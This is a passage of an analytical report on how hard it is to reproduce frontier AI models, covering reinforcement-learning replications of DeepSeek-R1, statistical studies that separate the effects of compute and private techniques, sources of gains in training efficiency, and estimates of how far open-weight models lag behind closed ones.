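|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 28.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 43.3 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 20.7 |
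| OpenThinker-7B | Imitating R1's solutions | 31.3 | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 12.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | Imitating R1's solutions | 20.0 | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 12.3 |

The imitation results were almost unchanged in the re-test, while the reinforcement learning results shrank. Oat-Zero's original AIME score came from a single run. Open-R1's model, which also learned by imitation, scored 48.3 ± 8.9 in the re-test, higher than in the survey, though the two figures may come from different versions. DeepSeek's small model scored 52.3, and the difference between it and Open-R1's re-test score is within the noise.

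How to interpret the reinforcement learning results depends on the starting model. Some groups tried to improve a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. Most of the gains were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain them. For example, one Open-RS model scored 31.3, compared with 28.7 for its starting model, but with ten runs each, the uncertainty in that 2.6-point difference is about 2.9 points. Of these models, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests.

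Other groups started from a plain pretrained model, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero, and Hochlehnert and colleagues did find significant gains from this approach. Open-Reasoner-Zero raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 3.3 to 19.7 on AIME 2024, and from 0 to 15.7 on AIME 2025. Most of the other groups' models still scored below the version of the same model that Alibaba had post-trained in the usual way. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the effect that DeepSeek described, but it is modest in small models, and most groups did not have a dependable recipe.

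Some of the gains also disappeared on newer questions. Oat-Zero beat its starting model by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025, which suggests that its developers had tuned it to the older test, perhaps unintentionally. The ByteDance team compared its model with DeepSeek's only on AIME 2024, so the three-point lead is weak evidence that its method is better, though its 20-point gain over plain GRPO is harder to dismiss.

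### What the papers left the replicators to find out

Replicators needed practice questions and, above all, a way to check the answers. According to DeepSeek's longer paper, the company collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, contest sites where anyone can read the problems. The sites do not publish the tests that decide whether a solution is right, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then ran known correct solutions on these inputs to remove faulty tests, and kept the tests that caught known wrong solutions. Replicators can quickly download the same problems but have to rebuild the tests.

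Checking mathematical answers is also difficult, because the same number can be written in many ways. The ByteDance team rewrote its questions so that a simple program could compare the answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for the whole number a + b + c. In another project, Bespoke-Stratos, the developers kept 25% of R1's solutions when they used fixed rules to decide which were correct, and 73% when they switched to a language model. A reader told only that the developers "kept the correct solutions" would not know that the choice of checker could nearly triple the amount of data.

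Zhang and colleagues also found that only two of the imitation projects they surveyed documented properly removing test questions from their training data, and that parts of one popular mathematics test had leaked into several of the public datasets. DeepSeek reports that, in mathematics alone, it removed about six million texts from its pretraining data to prevent such leaks. A replicator who skips this step may build a model that scores higher than the original even though it is worse.

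Tuning can determine whether a method seems to work. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second neural network to estimate how well an answer is going. PPO's λ setting controls how much the program relies on those estimates. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most public software, but nearly as well with λ at 1.0. Someone who tried PPO with the default would have blamed the algorithm for a problem caused by the setting. DeepSeek published this comparison only in the longer version of its paper, after several replicators had chosen PPO.

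DeepSeek's January paper described two failed approaches, which most developers' papers leave out. DeepSeek had tried to train a grader to score each step of the reasoning, but it could not reliably define a step or tell whether one was correct. It had also tried a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does. A competitor could save months by not trying these approaches first, though DeepSeek warned that its failures did not prove them hopeless. The company did not say how much time and computing it spent on them.

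This is one reason the published cost of R1 looks so small. DeepSeek put the additional training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour. R1-Zero took most of that, on 512 chips for about 198 hours. The figure leaves out the pretraining of V3-Base and the trial runs on a 30-billion-weight model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to go ahead with the large one. It is roughly what repeating the last steps would cost someone who already has the base model, data, software and right settings.

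Engineering was a larger obstacle for the groups rebuilding GPT-3 than for those rebuilding R1. EleutherAI spent more than a year writing and adapting its training software. Someone else's code would not have solved every problem, because each organisation has to design its training around its own chips and the connections between them. The ByteDance team could build on verl, a public framework for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek describes its own system as four parts, which generate answers, run the learned graders, apply the fixed rules and update the weights. To save time, it runs the slow rule checks while the chips are busy with other work. It also moves models out of the chips' memory when they are not in use. Developers have built some of this know-how into public software since 2022, but the projects in the surveys needed it only for models of at most 72 billion weights, about a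 ninth the size of R1.

### Knowing that something is possible

Some people think the most valuable thing a developer reveals is that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's 1954 running record, which other athletes soon matched. Once one laboratory succeeds, the others know it can be done and put more people on it.

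News that a project has worked could give many more organisations a reason to attempt it, even if it is no easier than before. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its managers give it a 10% chance of working. It is worth trying only if success would bring in more than $100 million. If a competitor then announces that it works, and the managers raise their estimate to 70%, success would need to bring in only about $14 million.

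The clearest case comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it easily won the field's main contest, CASP14. DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. That same day, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) described RoseTTAFold, an academic system that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's reading of a chart, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, where 100 is a perfect match. The academics had trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 chips.

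However, the academics knew more than AlphaFold 2's results. DeepMind had already revealed that the model went directly from groups of related protein sequences to a finished structure, used attention (the mechanism central to language models), and had a part that handled rotations in space consistently. The academics did not know the exact architecture, what quantity the training minimised, or DeepMind's training tricks. They made up for much of this in seven months, but RoseTTAFold still fell short of a perfect score by twice as much as AlphaFold 2 did. That gap roughly measures how much the unpublished details contributed, though differences in compute and staff probably account for some of it.

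With o1, outsiders again learned more than the fact of success, because OpenAI had shown that a model does better when it writes a longer chain of reasoning. OpenAI had not shown how to train a model to do this, so DeepSeek spent time on step-by-step graders and tree search before it settled on simple rewards. R1 followed four months after o1, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. These intervals understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The announcement may also have helped less than the intervals suggest, since DeepSeek had already developed GRPO in earlier work on mathematics and might have reached R1 before long anyway.

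The researcher who studied GPT-3's imitators guessed that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. This is a larger effect than the researcher estimated for any single document or dataset. But the researcher could not separate the effect of the news of GPT-3's success from the effects of the paper's contents, the excitement that followed, or what insiders may have passed on.

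The groups that benefited most from such news were already close to succeeding. DeepMind had the chips, DeepSeek had a strong base model and its own algorithm, and the RoseTTAFold team worked at an established centre for protein research. EleutherAI knew that GPT-3 was possible and had its settings, but lacked the chips to build one. The ByteDance team knew that reinforcement learning could take Qwen2.5-32B to 47 points, but its first attempt reached 30, and closing the gap required careful experiments. The examples are also biased, since people remember the breakthroughs that others quickly matched and may never hear about methods that a company has kept secret.

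Epoch AI points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which have far less computing power than the leading American companies, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. Some of those experiments must be for ideas of their own. But if papers and news of success were enough to copy the leaders, companies short of chips would have a strong reason to skip most of them.

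## How much of performance is due to compute and how much to private techniques

The leading developers have both more chips than most of their competitors and unpublished methods, so it is hard to tell which keeps them ahead. The difference matters to anyone attempting a functional reconstruction, because they can buy chips but have to rediscover private techniques or do without them.

### A comparison of 809 models

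In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and private techniques statistically. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a training compute figure for each model and its score, adjusted for lucky guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects. Most of the scores come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open-weight models.

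The study does not work with percentages directly, because a score cannot rise above 100%. It converts the fraction of right answers, y, into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. The study then fits one equation to all the models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

C is the training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much of it. δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, and represents shared progress, or improvements that reached developers in general. ν depends only on the developer, and the researchers interpret it as the developer's "secret sauce". Ten well-known developers each have their own ν, the rest are grouped by the size of their models, and all values of ν are relative to small developers. ε is the remainder for the individual model, and β₀ is a constant.

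The estimate of β is 0.79. It also serves as an exchange rate between compute and everything else, since an effect of size δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ/β)

For example, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with the same compute and the same developer. That gives M = 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, so a developer needed about 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 than in early 2023 to reach the same score. The table applies the same conversion to a model that starts at 50%.

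| Change | Equivalent increase in compute | Gain in log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 10 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Shared progress, first to last period | 7.5 | 0.69 | 67% |
| DeepSeek instead of a small developer | 2.3 | 0.28 | 57% |
| OpenAI instead of a small developer | about 10 | 0.81 | 69% |
| Microsoft instead of a small developer | 60.5 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 90th instead of 10th percentile of efficiency within a developer | 41 | 1.27 | 78% |

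Some of these factors are large, but compute varied much more. A model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th.

The researchers also asked how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The factors overlap because some developers train much larger models than others, and the overlap is attributed to whichever factor an analyst considers first. A Shapley decomposition averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, the developer alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 percentage points if considered first and 20 if considered second, so its average share is 30. The developer adds 30 or 10, so its average share is 20.

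Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, shared progress and the developer together explain about 21%, and 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from the major developers, compute explains 45% and 36% is unexplained. The paper puts the developer's share at 14–18% in its introduction and at 14–34% in its results, which also cover separate samples of the major developers' larger and smaller models.

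The unexplained part includes a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer. Some of this spread probably comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for one kind of task may do worse on a general test. Many entries are also variants of one another. The researchers found dataset sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 leaderboard models, and usually assigned each variant the same compute figure as its base model.

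To explain why the best models improved, the study compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute, which grew about 5,000-fold, contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta +0.3. The remaining −1.3 is the difference between the two models' own effects (ε). Llama 2 scored higher than the equation predicts for a Meta model with its compute, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than predicted for an OpenAI model with its compute.

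Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, with estimates of 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the baseline. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the baseline is a tiny model with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but a baseline of 10²² FLOP gives 52% for Llama 2 and 81% for GPT-4.5. Changes in log-odds do not depend on the baseline, and by that measure compute is still the largest contributor by a wide margin.

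However, that comparison is between a model from 2023 and one from 2025, so it concerns why the best models improved over time, not why one company's models are better than another's at the same date. If two companies train with the same compute, compute explains none of the difference between their models, and a private technique could decide which one leads.

Below the frontier, techniques mattered more. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% needed about 10²³·¹ FLOP. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B did slightly better with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction.

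### Errors in the compute figures

The study estimates training compute with a common formula, six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, so for 16 models the study used the *Models Table* at LifeArchitect.ai, which lists estimates for hundreds of models. The table estimates that GPT-4.5 has 4.5 trillion weights, and the study estimates the model's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10²⁷·⁶).

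The study's figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. At 35% of full speed, which is more realistic, they would have done 4.9 × 10²⁶, an eighth of the study's figure. Using Epoch AI's estimates for every closed model would make the study partly circular, because Epoch AI inferred some of them, including the one for Claude 3 Opus, from benchmark scores.

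A second error affects models that use only some of their weights for each token. The *Models Table* counts all of a model's weights, 685 billion for DeepSeek-V3, and the study's figure of 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP for V3 fits that count. But V3 uses only about 37 billion weights per token, so the figure should be about 18 times lower, or 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

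The researchers repeated their analysis without the 16 models from the *Models Table*, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. They report that compute is still the main cause of the improvement, but their figures for the total improvement are inconsistent. The four contributions sum to 1.2, the two scores differ by 1.8 in log-odds, and they give the total as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5. The next table shows how much of the gain over Llama 2 comes from compute under each of these totals, with β kept at 0.79.

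| Best model and count | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from compute | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as in the study | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5, largest cluster at 35% of full speed | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all weights | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights used per token | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 1.8 |

These corrections are rough, because recounting the compute of every model would also change β. After these corrections, compute still explains most of GPT-4.5's gain, but little more than a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's. The rest of DeepSeek-V3's gain has to come from better methods and data. The same correction implies that DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is probably too low.

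The value of β is also uncertain. In the smaller half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but in the larger half it adds only 0.47. With the lower value, compute would explain 1.7 of GPT-4.5's 2.5-point gain, and shared progress in the larger half would be equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. But that half has only 61 models and probably contains most of the guesses about closed models' compute, and random errors in those guesses would make the effect of compute look smaller than it is.

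The estimate of shared progress is also odd, because the gain over the first period was 0.70 by the middle period and 0.69 by the last. This plateau more likely reflects a change in the mix of models on the leaderboard than a halt in shared progress in mid-2024.

The compute estimates use a formula based on the size of the training text, so they omit the compute a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore left out ten reasoning models, including o1. When they put them back, compute was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier but accounted for a smaller share of it.

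MMLU-Pro also compares the best models poorly. Ten times the compute would add about 19 points to a score of 50%, but only about eight to GPT-4.5's score of 84.6%. Results were similar on a set of hard mathematics problems, where compute's share at the frontier was 73%, compared with 75% on MMLU-Pro, and the spread within developers was 186-fold. Neither test measures performance on long tasks that use computer tools, and the data end in March 2025, before developers had put much compute into training for such tasks.

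### Efficient developers are not always secretive ones

ν measures how well a developer's models score for their compute, whatever the reason. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill as possible reasons. A developer that trains on the answers of a stronger model gets a high ν, even though someone else paid for the compute behind those answers. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is an extreme case. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model of its own and retraining what was left, and 10²¹·⁴ FLOP covers only about 100 billion tokens of training for a model of that size. The compute Nvidia spent on the larger model does not appear.

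Nvidia and Microsoft, the developers with the highest factors, got these results mostly with small models whose weights anyone can download, and both have published papers on how they made the models. So a high ν can come from methods that other developers could read about but did not use.

For the companies that keep their methods private, the estimates are too uncertain to be useful. The study includes few of their models, and the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically significant. OpenAI's estimated factor of about 10 has a 95% range from roughly 0.2 to 550. The study provides good evidence that some developers use compute much more efficiently than others, but very little evidence about whether the leading closed developers lead because of private techniques.

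The equation also gives each developer a single ν for the whole period. If a company discovered something important in 2024, most of the benefit would appear in ε, along with noise and specialisation. If its competitors soon copied the discovery, the benefit would appear in δ as shared progress. In both cases, the equation would not count the technique as private, even though it began that way.

### Where gains in efficiency come from

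A rebuilder would want to know what has made training more efficient and whether those improvements are public. The best-known estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions account for this gain.

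The researchers started with a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language models mostly used before 2017. This is less than the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements have overlapping effects. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency.

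Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million weights. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. In both types of network the loss above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of compute, C^(−α), but α is larger for Transformers. If the two are equally good at some amount of compute C₀, then a Transformer matches an LSTM trained with compute C while using less compute by a factor of

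(C / C₀)^(1 − α_LSTM / α_Transformer)

If α for the LSTM were three-quarters of α for the Transformer, the gain would be the fourth root of C / C₀. It would grow from tenfold at 10,000 times C₀ to a hundredfold at 100 million times C₀ without any new invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their measurements to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Increasing the amount of training text in proportion to the number of weights, as DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper recommends, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. These numbers could be well off, because the calculation extrapolates the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude in compute.

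Both of the large improvements are public, including the Transformer, which Google published in 2017. This suggests that the most valuable ideas of the period did not stay private, although a study of this kind can only include published ideas. A published idea is also worth more to a developer with more chips, because it saves a larger multiple of compute at larger scale. A small laboratory may even reject a good idea because it makes little difference in small tests.

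Better training text is another large source of gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, trained small models with different combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times. Switching both was equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, less than the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied. Most of the collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so better selection of pages accounts for much of the gain from newer text.

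Dwarkesh warns against concluding that the recipes mattered little. Many of their improvements prevent very large training runs from failing, a benefit that tests with small models don't measure. The MIT comparison of 809 models has a similar limitation. If an unpublished technique lets a company use 100,000 chips at once, the study counts the gain as compute, so some of what it attributes to compute depends on private engineering.

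Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency improves. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year from the falling cost of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, after allowing for post-training, which most estimates leave out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold. It tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute, so it includes the compute saved by learning from the developers who reached that level first.

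These rates roughly indicate how far a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag behind. If its compute stayed fixed, it would reach the leader's present level after about two years at threefold a year, one year at tenfold, and seven months at 60-fold. The leader would have improved by then too, because the compute behind the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

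### Whether copying can make up for less compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot match them. It considered three ways to close the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each one narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

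Epoch AI doubts that companies with fewer chips will invent faster. Testing ideas at scale takes compute, and richer companies also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders also copy, by reading other companies' papers and hiring their staff. Copying is slow too, because even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow the gap several-fold but not to close it.

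Figures on research spending give more reason for optimism about copying. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development, one year | Share spent on final training runs |
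|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent about nine-tenths of this money on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. A competitor that already knew what OpenAI had learned, and needed no experiments of its own, could pay for the same final training runs with about a tenth of the budget. In principle, perfect knowledge of the leader's methods could offset a tenfold gap in compute.

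In practice, neither Chinese company came close to this. Z.ai spent nearly as large a share on things other than final runs as OpenAI did, despite being able to learn from OpenAI's example. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, but the difference depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and without its video models the share could be as low as 12.2%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Spending outside final runs may be high partly because a published method still needs testing on a company's own data and chips, as the groups that tried to repeat R1's training found. Even if Z.ai had put its whole $216 million into final runs, it would have spent less than half as much on them as OpenAI did.

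Barnett (2025) disagrees that inventing new methods takes a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 published pretraining techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimates how much compute the original experiments needed. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on one machine with eight older chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, although getting a 352-fold gain from it took far more compute. The list also leaves out failed experiments, the later work of confirming that a technique holds up in large models, and everything the closed developers have kept private.

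GPT-5 is the best evidence that performance depends on more than compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million.

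When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, the technique behind it was private and improved performance about as much as ten times the compute would. Epoch AI considers a compute gap of that size too large to overcome. DeepSeek published a working method four months later, so even a valuable secret may not protect a company for long. The technique also didn't let OpenAI cut back on chips. Its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI expected the model after GPT-5 to use more training compute again.

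The amounts have grown since then. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. OpenAI researchers published the basic relationship between compute and performance in 2020, but a rebuilder still has to obtain the chips and the electricity to run them.

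## How close models with public weights, recipes or data come to the frontier

Testing models that are partly or wholly public gives more direct evidence of how much private techniques contribute than comparing scores and compute does. These models are open-weight, fully open, or trained only on openly licensed text. A more open model is better evidence of what a rebuilder could do with public information, but the most open models are also much smaller than the best closed ones.

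### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

People often measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day customers could use a closed model with at least the same score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Progress Index puts models from different years on one scale.

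Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. Amazon released its weights on December 1, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 had reached that level, so by December 3 its lag was 177 days.

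The lag of the best open-weight model is smallest on the day of its release. It then grows by a day every day, and drops when someone releases a better open-weight model. If K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model for another two months, its lag would reach five months.

Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can add months to a lag. Ergo scores only 14 points less than K3.1 Pro but is 84 days further behind. The same happens on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by November 2025, five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, which is within the margin of error, its lag would have been at least eight months.

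Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Their scores differed by an average of 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points. The two point figures are not comparable, because 7 points was similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the older scores, but those models are less than three points apart in the newer ones.

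Mozilla estimates the lag at 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time. METR expresses length as the time the task would take a person. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models can. The length for open-weight models has doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because open-weight developers make some of their progress by following the leaders, and they would have less to follow as they drew level.

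In computer security the lag is longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's security index in October 2026. Outside security, it reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

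| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, at release | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
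| AISI | Computer security | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best at the time | About 7 months |

Some of the differences between these estimates come from dates and averaging. Epoch AI's four months is an average that ends before Moonshot released Kimi K3, while Raschka's 64 days describes one strong model when it was closest to the frontier. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of tasks. By Mozilla's figures, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, half a point less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro scores 41%, compared with 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general index averages over strengths and weaknesses like these, so an overall lag of about three months is compatible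 with a lag of seven months in security.

Assessing the risk of misuse requires knowing how far open models trail the frontier in the dangerous skill, and whether the level they have already reached is harmful. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because models soon reach the top scores on each test. They divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. But there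 have been only three eras, and the result depends on where one draws the lines between them. Raschka's lags at release show no steady decline: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. Both findings can be true, because open-weight developers may match the first reasoning model sooner than before while closed developers move on to something better.

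### What a short lag leaves open

A lag of a few months does not show that public information is enough to build such a model. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights but little of what went into training them, and none of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined came with its data recipe. Moonshot may have used private text, private techniques and the outputs of closed models to make Kimi K3. It also needed a lot of hardware, since K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The short lag is good evidence that a closed developer's lead over a well-funded company with secrets of its own does not last long, but it is much weaker evidence about what a newcomer could do with only the published papers.

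The published lags also compare release dates, and a laboratory may finish a model long before it sells it. Raschka points out that private models may have reached the same scores earlier. The lag between finished models is

lag at release + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay,

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose Anthropic finished Claude Fable 5.1 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot finished K3.1 Pro 10 days before. The lag would then be 114 days instead of 64.

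Outsiders rarely learn how long these delays are, but some have been long. DeepMind had Gopher for about a year before publishing anything about it. Epoch AI lists a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no ECI score for it. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that the leading laboratories could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. The measured lag would then be shorter than the real one, and competitors would have no access to the best model's answers.

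### The strongest fully open model

Fully open models are a better test because outsiders can see what went into them and try to repeat the training. Lambert starts his timeline of such models with BLOOM, a community project from July 2022. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of how much developers disclose, lists several recent ones, including the Swiss Apertus-70B, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. Interconnects AI reports that Apertus has since been trained by its developers on another 2 trillion tokens to make version 1.5.

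Some of these projects have very small teams. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that the Marin project trained in public, using open-source software and Google's chips. On most days, one person kept the training run going.

In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) called its Olmo 3-Think 32B the strongest fully open reasoning model and said it was competitive with Alibaba's Qwen 3. Alibaba had released Qwen 3 in April, so the best fully open model was about seven months behind an open-weight model of similar size. Much larger open-weight models were better still.

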